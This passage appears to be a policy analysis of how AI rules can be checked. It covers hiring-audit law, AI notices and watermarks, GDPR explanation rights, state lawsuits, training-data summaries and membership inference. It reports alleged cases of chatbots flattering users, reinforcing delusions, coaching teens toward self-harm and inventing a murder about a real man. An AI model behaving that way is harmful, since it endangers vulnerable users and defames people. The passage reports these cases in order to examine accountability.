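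Public trackers also count different things. SkillSyncer had recorded 267 layoff events by July 2026 and found AI or automation explicitly cited in 56 percent of them, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). SkillSyncer's share is of events and Challenger's is of jobs, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Both also depend on what companies choose to announce. Oracle's annual filing for 2026 showed a workforce about 21,000 smaller than a year before and discussed the adoption of AI in a separate statement, so readers cannot tell how far the two are connected.

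### What better data can settle

Researchers can look at who has a job instead of asking employers for their motives. In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported no widespread displacement, but found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Researchers can measure such a gap, but its cause is still open to argument. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, told a Senate subcommittee in July that the data on young workers fit slower hiring better than layoffs, and that some of the slowdown may have begun before the major generative models came out (Roll Call, *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts*, 2026).

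Remote work is another possible explanation. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely done at a computer, and many can be done from home. If companies find it harder to train beginners remotely, they will hire fewer of them in these jobs, with or without AI. Researchers could try to separate the two causes by comparing jobs that are exposed to AI but hard to do remotely with jobs that are easy to do remotely but not exposed to AI, though there may be too few of either kind.

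If slower hiring is the main effect, layoff notices won't show it. The insurance company could leave another 150 posts empty as people retired without having to report them in a WARN notice. The New York and Hawley-Warner bills would at least require companies to count the posts they chose not to refill because of AI. California has also announced a tracker built on unemployment insurance claims, described in Mondaq's *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026). It doesn't rely on employers' explanations, but it will tend to miss graduates who never got a first job, because people generally need a work history to claim.

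Developers hold another part of the evidence. Anthropic has published its Economic Index since February 2025. The company sorts samples of conversations with its Claude models by the occupational tasks they resemble, using a government database of what each job involves, and estimates how often people hand over a task entirely or work through it with the model. The index can show early on that tasks such as bookkeeping are moving to AI, but it can't show that a bookkeeper has lost her job, since the user may be a student or a shop owner who never employed one. It also covers only one company's users, and outsiders can't repeat the sorting without access to private conversations. None of the four laws on frontier models requires such reports.

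Palagashvili's own proposal looks more promising. She would link companies' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and wages, and add occupations to the wage records that employers already file. Researchers could then compare companies that use AI with similar ones that don't. The comparison would be imperfect, because early adopters may differ in other ways that affect hiring, but it wouldn't depend on executives' explanations for job cuts.

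### Decisions that don't depend on the cause

A retraining office mostly needs to know who is losing work, where, when and with which skills. California's new notices will contain much of this, and they go to both local workforce boards and the state. If 120 claims handlers in Fresno are about to lose their jobs, the board can start arranging courses within the 60-day notice period. Knowing that software is taking over claims work also helps, because retraining people for the same work elsewhere would then be a mistake. Whether the company's total was 120 or 300 matters much less. Colleges could also use repeated notices from one industry to decide which courses to review, provided that officials treat the notices as leads and not as a count.

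The reason a company gives for layoffs matters far more when money depends on it. The first version of New York's AI Labor Information Act would have taxed companies that replaced workers with AI. Its sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, dropped the tax because she had no clear answer about where the revenue would go. The tax would also have given the insurance company a strong reason to blame its layoffs on the merger rather than AI.

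Some federal proposals rely on figures that officials can measure, so nobody has to decide why a particular person was dismissed. A bill from Senator Ron Wyden would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5 percent, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. A House bill would tax AI companies on how much text their models process, at a rate that rises with unemployment.

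### Hiring software and Local Law 144

An employer's use of software to rank applicants should be easier to establish than its reasons for cutting a job. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is the best-studied attempt to make employers disclose that use. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates.

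The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning of possible discrimination. But *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law doesn't require the employer to act on a low ratio. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules leave open whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. The two could give different ratios, because recruiters may not follow the tool's ranking.

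For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required postings. They found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5 percent, and notices to applicants from 13. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected every published report they could find, which came to 44 by early November 2024.

These figures suggest widespread noncompliance but can't establish it, because the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a person's decision. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, includes this test in *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). Under the city's rule, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a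 human conclusion.

Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring CVs. The law applies to one because it rejects everyone who scores below 60, but not to the other, which gives the score the same weight as a recruiter's opinion. If neither posts a report, an applicant looking at their websites can't distinguish them from each other or from a company that uses no software. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it and doesn't have to explain its decision to anyone. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which a missing report doesn't show whether an employer obeyed or broke the law.

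The city has done little to find out more. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called its enforcement ineffective. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 cases of "potential non-compliance", in the wording of AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The word "potential" matters, since coverage depends on how each employer uses the software internally. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department handled complaints inconsistently and did little proactive enforcement, and that it has agreed to most of the recommendations. (They write for a firm that sells bias audits, so stricter enforcement would be good for its business.)

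The city could make an employer's silence easier to interpret by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a signed statement, even those that believe they are exempt. An employer claiming exemption would name any software it uses to assess applicants and explain why the law doesn't cover it. Failing to file would then be a breach in itself, and an inspector could check a statement against the software's settings and the employer's vendor contract. This would help the regulator more than applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, about its study with Cornell University and the Data & Society institute, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

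Newer state laws use similar tests to decide which software they cover. Connecticut will require employers to tell applicants about hiring software from October 2027, but only where its output is a "substantial factor" in the decision. Colorado's law applies to software that "materially influences" a decision, and commenters on the draft rules have asked what that means. A federal court has stayed enforcement of the Colorado law. Since January 2026, Illinois has instead prohibited employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect. An Illinois employer with a ratio of 0.75 may therefore have to defend that result in court, while a New York City employer with the same ratio complies with Local Law 144 once it has published the figure and notified applicants.

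## Notices, labels and personal access rights in daily life

New York City's hiring law gives an applicant notice that software will assess her, but no explanation if she doesn't get the job. Outside work, people may similarly not know whether they are talking to a customer-service bot, whether a video of a politician is real or why they were refused a phone contract. Legislators have responded by requiring notices that a person is dealing with AI and marks and labels on generated content, and by giving people rights to see their data and the reasons for decisions about them. Most of these rules bind the company that runs a product, which may never have trained a model.

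| Rule | Applies from | What an inspector can check | What the check leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1): AI notices | August 2, 2026 | Whether a clear notice appears when a conversation starts | Whether the user is any safer for knowing |
| California SB 243: companion chatbots | January 1, 2026 | Whether notices and reminders appear, and whether a suicide protocol is online | Whether the protocol works in a long conversation |
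| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) and (4): marks and labels | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for marks from older systems | Whether new output carries a mark that software can detect, and whether a deepfake has a label | Whether unmarked content is genuine, and whether viewers are less easily misled |
| California AI Transparency Act | August 2, 2026 | Whether a provider's free tool recognises its own images, video and audio | The same, and anything about text, which the act doesn't cover |
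| GDPR, Article 15: access to data and reasons | May 25, 2018 | Whether the company replied, and whether the reply matches its records | Whether the decision was fair |
| EU AI Act, Article 86: explanation of decisions | Probably of little use before December 2, 2027 | Whether the explanation describes the AI system's role | Whether a person would have decided differently without it |

### Notices that a user is dealing with AI

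Under Article 50 of the AI Act, providers of chatbots, voice assistants and AI agents must tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. In its non-binding guidelines, the European Commission interprets this exception narrowly. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* gives a coding assistant for professional developers as an obvious case, and says the exception is harder to meet for products that children or elderly people may use. A sentence buried in the terms and conditions does not count as a notice.

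An inspector can test most of this by opening the product. AI agents are harder to test because they must also disclose whom they are acting for. If an agent phones a landlord and says it represents a Ms Novak, the inspector can confirm that it said so, but needs the operator's records to find out whether Ms Novak sent it.

California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and can keep up a relationship over many sessions. As passed in 2025, the law requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person might think it is. Operators must always tell users they know to be minors and, by default, remind them at least every three hours that the companion is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must also have and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and the protocol must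 include referrals to crisis services.

An inspector could register as a 14-year-old, chat for three hours and check whether the reminder appears. But a child who gives a false age may never see it. A published protocol is also weak evidence of how the chatbot behaves after weeks of intimate conversation.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That number will be hard to interpret. A rise from 1,000 to 2,000 could mean that more users were in distress, that the software had become better at detecting distress, or that the product had more users.

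Knowing that a companion is artificial does not necessarily protect someone who has become attached to it. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* that year that a message above the chats reminded users that everything the characters said was made up, and that Setzer knew he was not talking to a real person. One case can't show that notices never help, but they are meant to keep people from mistaking a chatbot for a person, and Setzer had not made that mistake. California has since gone beyond notices with laws, signed by Governor Newsom in September 2026, that require companies to assess the risks to children before they release new chatbots, with penalties of up to $1 million per child for harm.

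### Marks for software and labels for people

Article 50 separates marks, which software reads, from labels, which people read. The provider of a system that generates images, audio, video or text must mark its output. The business or person who uses the system must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest.

The 2026 amendments changed the compliance dates only for marks. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems on the market before August 2, 2026 have until December 2 to comply, while newer systems had to comply from August.

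A mark can be metadata, a signed note attached to a file that records which system made it. A screenshot doesn't preserve this note. A watermark is harder to remove because it is a pattern in the content itself. A common method for text uses a secret key to sort the possible next words into two equal groups, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one of them. About half the words in ordinary writing would come from this favoured group. If the watermarked model chooses 60 percent of its words from that group, a 50-word message would contain about 30 favoured words instead of 25, but roughly one in ten human-written messages of that length would also reach 30 by chance. A 200-word message from the model would contain about 120 favoured words instead of 100, and only about three in a thousand human-written messages of that length would reach 120.

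Short texts are therefore a problem for any watermarking rule. The EU's voluntary code of practice exempts text of less than about 150 words from watermarking. For most other content, it requires at least two marking techniques, because the European Commission has found no single technique that meets the Act's standards. By November 18, 2026, the Commission had listed 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Signatories promise to follow the code, but someone still has to test the marks.

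An inspector can test a provider's watermark by generating a thousand images, cropping and compressing them, and counting how many the provider's detector still recognises. But a fraudster can use a model that adds no watermark, so an unmarked picture may still be fake. If people get used to seeing marks, they may trust unmarked pictures more than they should.

A publisher doesn't need to label an AI-generated article if a competent person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This exception is difficult to police. A reader who sees no label can't tell whether a journalist wrote the article, an editor reviewed AI-generated text or the publisher broke the law. Under the code, publishers who rely on the exception should therefore document their review process, so that inspectors have records to check.

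California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. But each tool only has to recognise its own company's content, so a voter with a suspicious video might have to try several. The EU code addresses this by requiring providers to make their watermark detectors work together by February 2, 2027. From 2027, large online platforms in California must also show users any standard provenance data a file carries.

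### Experiments on labels

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants, chosen at random, that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's views moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

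The experiment was a fair test of persuasion by argument. Its result doesn't necessarily mean the participants were gullible, because a good argument for paying athletes is still good if a machine wrote it. The experiment is less informative about fake evidence, where the origin matters much more.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, reports three experiments in which participants watched a deepfake of a person committing or confessing to an offence. Warnings reduced the video's influence on judgments of guilt but did not eliminate it, even among people who said they believed the warning.

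Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief in headlines and willingness to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole article without supervision, which is often wrong.

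So labels may do little to reduce the influence of a persuasive argument, only partly counter a fake video, and unfairly reduce trust in an accurate report. They still let people know that AI was used, which they may want to know for other reasons, and a detectable mark helps journalists trace a forgery.

AI labels may also matter more to officials than to the people who see them. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers. Of the three groups, policymakers were the most likely to prioritise knowing that an output came from AI, and users were the most likely to prioritise its accuracy. Only 28 percent of users said current transparency practices met their needs very well. Users especially missed an indication of how confident the system was in its answer. Participants came from an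 online panel and personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for the wider public.

### A refused phone contract

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets anyone ask a company for the personal data it holds about them. If the company used a fully automated process to make a significant decision about them, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

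The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that indicated very good credit and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

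Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain itself. The company claimed trade secrecy and lost in court in 2019. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the company had already said enough, although the company had sent CK nothing new. CK still did not know why she couldn't have the phone contract.

A second Austrian court appointed an expert to work out what information CK needed. He listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answer. But that list would contain other people's data, and the company regarded its method as secret. The court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

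The Court of Justice ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation and use it to challenge the decision, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that the company could tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, if the pass mark were 50, the company might say that she scored 44 and would have scored 52 after three years at the same address instead of one. The company also had to explain why the score it sent her differed from the assessment that lost her the contract.

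The court ruled that a company claiming trade secret protection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law could not, as a general rule, exclude access to trade secrets.

Under this arrangement, CK gets a short explanation she can understand and use, while an official who has the formula can verify it by rerunning the formula to see whether her score was really 44. The official could catch a false explanation, but an accurate one can still describe an unfair rule. For example, the length of time at an address might be a poor guide to whether someone will pay €10 a month.

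Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR's right to an explanation does not. The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company may avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. Article 86 applies even if a person decides, provided that the decision relies on a high-risk AI system and significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The affected person can then ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. But the 2026 amendments postponed the rules on high-risk systems used for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring until December 2, 2027. Article 86 depends on that category, so people probably cannot use it effectively before then.

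### The same request to a general chatbot

The Austrian privacy group noyb has tried to use the GDPR against false statements by ChatGPT. Its first complaint, filed with the Austrian data protection authority in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date. It could block answers mentioning the person's name, but that would also block accurate information.

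A complaint in Norway in March 2025 was more serious. Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crimes and sentence were false, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. ChatGPT later began searching the web for information about people and stopped repeating the story. noyb argues that the false information may still be in the model.

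Holmen's position was harder than CK's, partly because the right to an explanation of an automated decision probably didn't apply to him. ChatGPT had made a false statement about him, but nobody had refused him a contract or a job because of it. He could still ask OpenAI for his personal data and demand a correction.

The technical difficulty is greater. Dun & Bradstreet had a record of CK, a formula and a score, so it could show her the inputs and correct any that were wrong. A chatbot's model is billions of numbers, and no particular entry contains "Holmen" and "murder". The sentence may not exist until someone asks a question, and a slightly different question may produce a different sentence. OpenAI can search a user's stored conversations, but most of the people ChatGPT discusses did not write those conversations and may not even have an account. (Whether their data was in the training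 set is a separate question, and the answer would not explain an invented crime.)

Explaining a result by showing what would have changed it doesn't help much either. CK could learn that two more years at her address would have changed the result. Holmen might learn that the accusation disappears when his middle name is added to the question, but he would learn nothing useful about why the model connected him with a murder or how to stop it from doing so.

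A regulator can at least test a correction. If OpenAI says it has fixed the problem, an inspector could ask the original question 1,000 times. If the accusation never appears, it probably occurs in fewer than 0.3 percent of answers to that question. But the inspector can't try every question a neighbour or employer might ask. A filter on Holmen's name is easier to verify, though it also hides true information and affects anyone else with the same name.

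### What the states rely on in suits over chatbot harm

American states trying to hold chatbot companies responsible for harm have mostly used older, broader laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed its own suit, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT wins users' trust by being agreeable and then reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others.

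The eight states rely on consumer protection law. Arizona's complaint accuses OpenAI of deceptive marketing and of concealing features designed to simulate human compassion, according to KJZZ's *Arizona AG sues OpenAI, says chatbot exposes kids to serious harms* (2026). Such a case involves comparing what a company told customers with what it knew and how the product behaved. It doesn't need a special AI disclosure law, because general consumer law already forbids deceiving customers. Such cases also give companies a reason to promise less about safety, as rules on published safety frameworks do.

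Oregon sued OpenAI on November 17, and some of its claims don't depend on what the company said. Legal Reader's *Oregon Sues OpenAI for Endangering Child and Misleading Parents* reports that the state also alleges negligence and calls ChatGPT a public nuisance. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI calls the company's products defective. If such claims succeed, an honest notice that a chatbot is artificial would not excuse a dangerous design.

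These are allegations, and some will be difficult to prove. NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"* notes that it is unclear how the conversations in Kentucky's complaint came about. This matters because a tester can push a chatbot towards an extreme answer. Oregon's attorney general said that no specific incident in his state had prompted the suit. It may also be hard to prove that the chatbot caused a particular injury, since there are usually other possible causes in a vulnerable teenager's life.

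Other claims, such as those about parental alerts, are easier to check. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections and parental controls. Oregon alleges that the service did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders (KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026)). An investigator can link a parent's account to a test account, ask about those topics and see whether an alert arrives. OpenAI says no system can be perfect and that it will keep working with experts on further safeguards.

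The states also want changes to the product. Oregon is asking for stronger safeguards as well as at least $2.035 billion. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports a recent precedent in social media, in which Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. Those protections bound only Meta, and a teenager who finds a safer ChatGPT too restrictive can likewise switch to another company's chatbot.

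## Checking training data and computing use

An investigator can test a chatbot's parental alerts by opening an account, but using the product reveals much less about how the developer built the model. California and the EU require developers to describe their training data, and all four frontier laws regulate models based on training compute. Developers have records of both, while outsiders usually have only the finished model. Outsiders can sometimes use the model to show that a developer trained it on a particular text, but they can almost never show that a list of sources is complete.

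### Levels of data disclosure

A novelist checking whether a company trained a model on her book needs different information from a hospital checking whether the training data covered patients like its own. Shen and colleagues divide data disclosure into levels and match each purpose to the lowest level that could serve it.

| Level | What outsiders receive | A purpose it could serve | What checking it would take |
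| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description of the data | Sources, size, processing, and whether the data include personal or copyrighted material | Choosing a product that doesn't use personal data | A regulator with access to the data, or complaints about what the model reveals |
| Description of the supply chain | Who collected the data, when and how, with which licences and workers | Judging whether the developer respected licences and paid workers fairly | Contracts, or complaints from owners and workers |
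| Membership queries | A yes or no for a particular document | Finding out whether a developer used a book, a person's data or a test question | The actual training data |
| Samples | A portion of the data | Judging whether the data represent a population | Evidence that the sample is random and that the developer used it |
| Full data | Everything the developer used in one or more stages of training | Checking representativeness thoroughly | Evidence that nothing is missing |

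California's training data law (AB 2013) and the EU's summary rule require developers only to describe their training data in writing. A novelist who wants to know whether the data includes her book needs to be able to submit a membership query, which asks whether a particular work is in the data. Neither law provides for this. Developers object that answering such queries is costly and may expose trade secrets. They would also have to decide what counts as her book, since the data might contain a pirated scan full of errors, a translation or a long quotation in a review.

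An AI model that trained on test questions can score well from memory, so a developer may state that it removed them from its data. To check this for particular questions, a tester needs membership queries, which show whether a given text is in the training data. But sending secret questions to the developer would reveal them, so the tester would need a search tool that keeps no copy of them.

Full access to the data still wouldn't show whether a model treats people fairly. A developer can compensate for unbalanced data by giving extra weight to groups that appear rarely, and later training choices can make a model unfair even when its data is balanced. The hospital would learn more by testing the model on its own patients' records.

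### AB 2013 and the EU template

AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data covering twelve items. Four describe the data: their sources or owners, how they serve the system's purpose, the number of data points, and their types. Four concern legal status: whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain personal information, and whether they contain aggregate consumer information. The last four cover cleaning and other processing, the period of collection, the dates of first use, and any use of synthetic (machine-generated) data.

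Industry groups objected to the bill, and legislators changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary". They also let developers give the number of data points as a general range. (xAI, which makes the Grok models, is challenging the law in court.)

The EU requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content using a standard six-page form. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the form's three parts. The first identifies the provider, the model and the kinds of data. The second describes the data sources, including public datasets, private datasets, material scraped from the web, user data and synthetic data. The third covers how the provider handled copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

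The European Commission calls the disclosures required by its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) a "common minimal baseline". Providers must name the most heavily scraped websites, generally the top 10 percent by amount of content, so a small newspaper may not appear even if the provider scraped every article. They give the amount of text in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Maynard, a blogger who compiles the summaries into a dataset, thinks they are mainly useful for comparing providers, because each summary reveals so little.

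Copyright holders want developers to disclose more. According to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), a European Parliament report calls for developers to list every copyrighted work they used in training. The novelist could search such a list for her title, but a regulator would still have to find out whether the developer had left titles off.

### What developers have published

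OpenAI's AB 2013 notice lists its sources as "publicly available data, data that we partner with third parties to access", information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI, from advertising to Gemini. It says its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright", which nobody could prove false because it is true whatever the data contain. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's notice the most detailed of the three, but judged none of them specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

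Under the EU rule, a provider must publish a summary of its training data by the time the model goes on the market. The duty began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* describes how OpenAI, Google and Mistral instead published short passages about training data in their model documentation. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort and colleagues report that by January 12, 2026, they could find only five summaries that used the template, none from a leading developer. Four passed their quality assessment. The best was for Apertus, a Swiss open model, and the one that failed was for Microsoft's Phi. A small team could evidently complete the form, so difficulty doesn't explain why the large companies haven't published theirs.

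Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement on August 2, 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, about seven months after the model's release. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29, though the model was released in April. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) was on time, dated September 2, a day before the model's rollout began. A credible threat of fines seems the most likely reason for the change.

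The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin counted the summaries in August and reported the results in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Its researchers found some almost by accident, on pages far from the models they described. "Missing" therefore means that the researchers searched hard and didn't find a summary, though the company may have published one.

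It can also be unclear whether a model needs its own summary. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra among the models without one. But OpenAI's summaries also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so the company may think an earlier summary covers GPT-5.6 Terra. An outsider can't settle this without knowing what OpenAI counts as one lifecycle.

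In a later post, Maynard notes that Google answered only three of the six questions about sources in its published form. A blank answer on user data could mean that Google used none, or that it chose not to say. Signing the EU's voluntary code of practice doesn't guarantee fuller answers. *MÖVE* (2026), an assessment of models for the German public sector, found that companies that had signed scored only slightly higher on documentation than those that hadn't. Their advantage was mostly in information for users, such as intended uses, rather than training data.

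The Commission's AI Office has begun to follow up, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents providers and saw the process from their side. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not taken part in informal talks. These requests should produce more summaries, but someone still has to check whether the summaries are true, which is harder than making companies publish them.

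### Testing whether a developer used a text

Membership inference is a way to estimate from a model's behaviour whether a developer trained it on a particular text. It relies on models becoming better at predicting the text they are trained on.

1. Obtain the probability that the model gives to each successive word of the text. Many commercial products don't reveal these probabilities.
2. Do the same for similar texts that the developer could not have used, such as unpublished drafts by the same writer from the same period.
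3. Choose a cut-off, and measure how often the test wrongly flags the unpublished texts.
4. Apply the cut-off to the disputed text.

*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) introduced the method and reported a median accuracy of 94 percent on models built with Google's service and 74 percent on those built with Amazon's. But those models only sorted shopping records into categories, and each was trained on just 10,000 records. A large language model may train on an article only once, among trillions of words, and much of the article's content also appears elsewhere, so training on it usually makes at most a tiny difference to the model's predictions.

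Some researchers have also tested the method badly, by comparing older texts, which the model had seen, with newer ones, which it hadn't. The method may have separated the two groups by the recent names and events in the newer texts. If so, it would fail to tell which of two articles from the same week the model had seen.

Even a fairly good test gives weak evidence about a single article. Suppose a test flags 60 percent of the articles a developer used and 5 percent of those it didn't. If a publisher tests 10,000 articles and the developer used 500 of them, the test would correctly flag 300 and wrongly flag 475, so most of the flagged articles would be false alarms.

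The publisher can learn more by considering all the articles together. If the developer had used none of them, the test should have flagged about 500, but it flagged 775. That is far more than chance would produce, so the developer probably used some of the articles, even though the publisher can't say which. But this conclusion assumes a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. If the rate for this publisher's style of writing were 8 percent, the test would flag about 800 articles even if the developer had used none.

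Personal data are even harder to check because, as *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) points out, several people may share the details a test looks for. A woman who finds that a model recognises her name, job and home town may have found someone else's data. She could be certain the data were hers only if the training data covered the whole population, in which case she would already know she was included.

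Access to a model's weights and internal activity allows stronger tests of whether particular data was used in training. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) compares methods by the access they need. An inspector who has the complete training data can check it directly instead of inferring what it contains.

### Marking data before a developer collects it

A publisher can prepare better evidence in advance by planting a mark in its own pages. It generates 1,000 random strings of characters, picks one at random, hides it on many pages and keeps the other 999 secret. After a new model comes out, the publisher checks which string the model predicts best. If the model wasn't trained on any of them, the planted string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first, so the publisher knows the false-alarm rate without having to estimate it.

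This test is much more convincing than ordinary membership inference, but it can't detect text that developers collected before the publisher marked it. A developer's cleaning software may also delete strings that look like rubbish, and the model may not learn a string that appears too rarely. Other websites may have copied the marked pages, so a positive result shows that the text reached the training data but not who supplied it.

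Developers can use a related method to check whether rivals have trained on their models' answers. If a company watermarks its model's answers, traces of the watermark may appear in a rival's model trained on them. That would help the company enforce terms of use that forbid such training.

### Completing a text the developer removed

A simpler test is to type the opening of an article and see whether the model produces the rest word for word. A model is very unlikely to reproduce a long, unusual passage by chance. But *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can sometimes complete a passage word for word even though its developer had removed that passage from the training data.

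Researchers trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of text. They then gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document, and in 151,598 cases it produced the next 25 exactly. They deleted every exact copy of those passages and trained a new model from scratch. Across the model sizes they tried, the new models could still complete up to 40 percent of the deleted passages. When the researchers instead deleted anything that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new models could still complete about 1 percent.

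The model could still complete some of the deleted passages because near-copies, which differed by a word or a punctuation mark, had survived the deletion. Other passages followed a pattern that anyone could continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment with another model, found that many of the passages a model completes are software licences and other boilerplate. So if a model completes a distinctive page of the novelist's book, that is still good evidence that the developer used her book or something very close to it, but a completed copyright notice is almost no evidence.

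Liu and colleagues then showed how a developer could exploit the same effect. They took texts too recent for existing models to have seen, including part of a *New York Times* article, and made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each. One method replaced about half the tokens with random ones. After brief training on such versions, even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce the original text exactly. An inspector who searched the training files for sentences from the original could find none.

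The experiment doesn't show that any company has done this, but it shows that a company's statement that it searched its data and found no copy is weak reassurance, because the result depends on how the company defined a copy. Inspectors should search for close matches as well as exact ones, and examine the programs that prepared the data.

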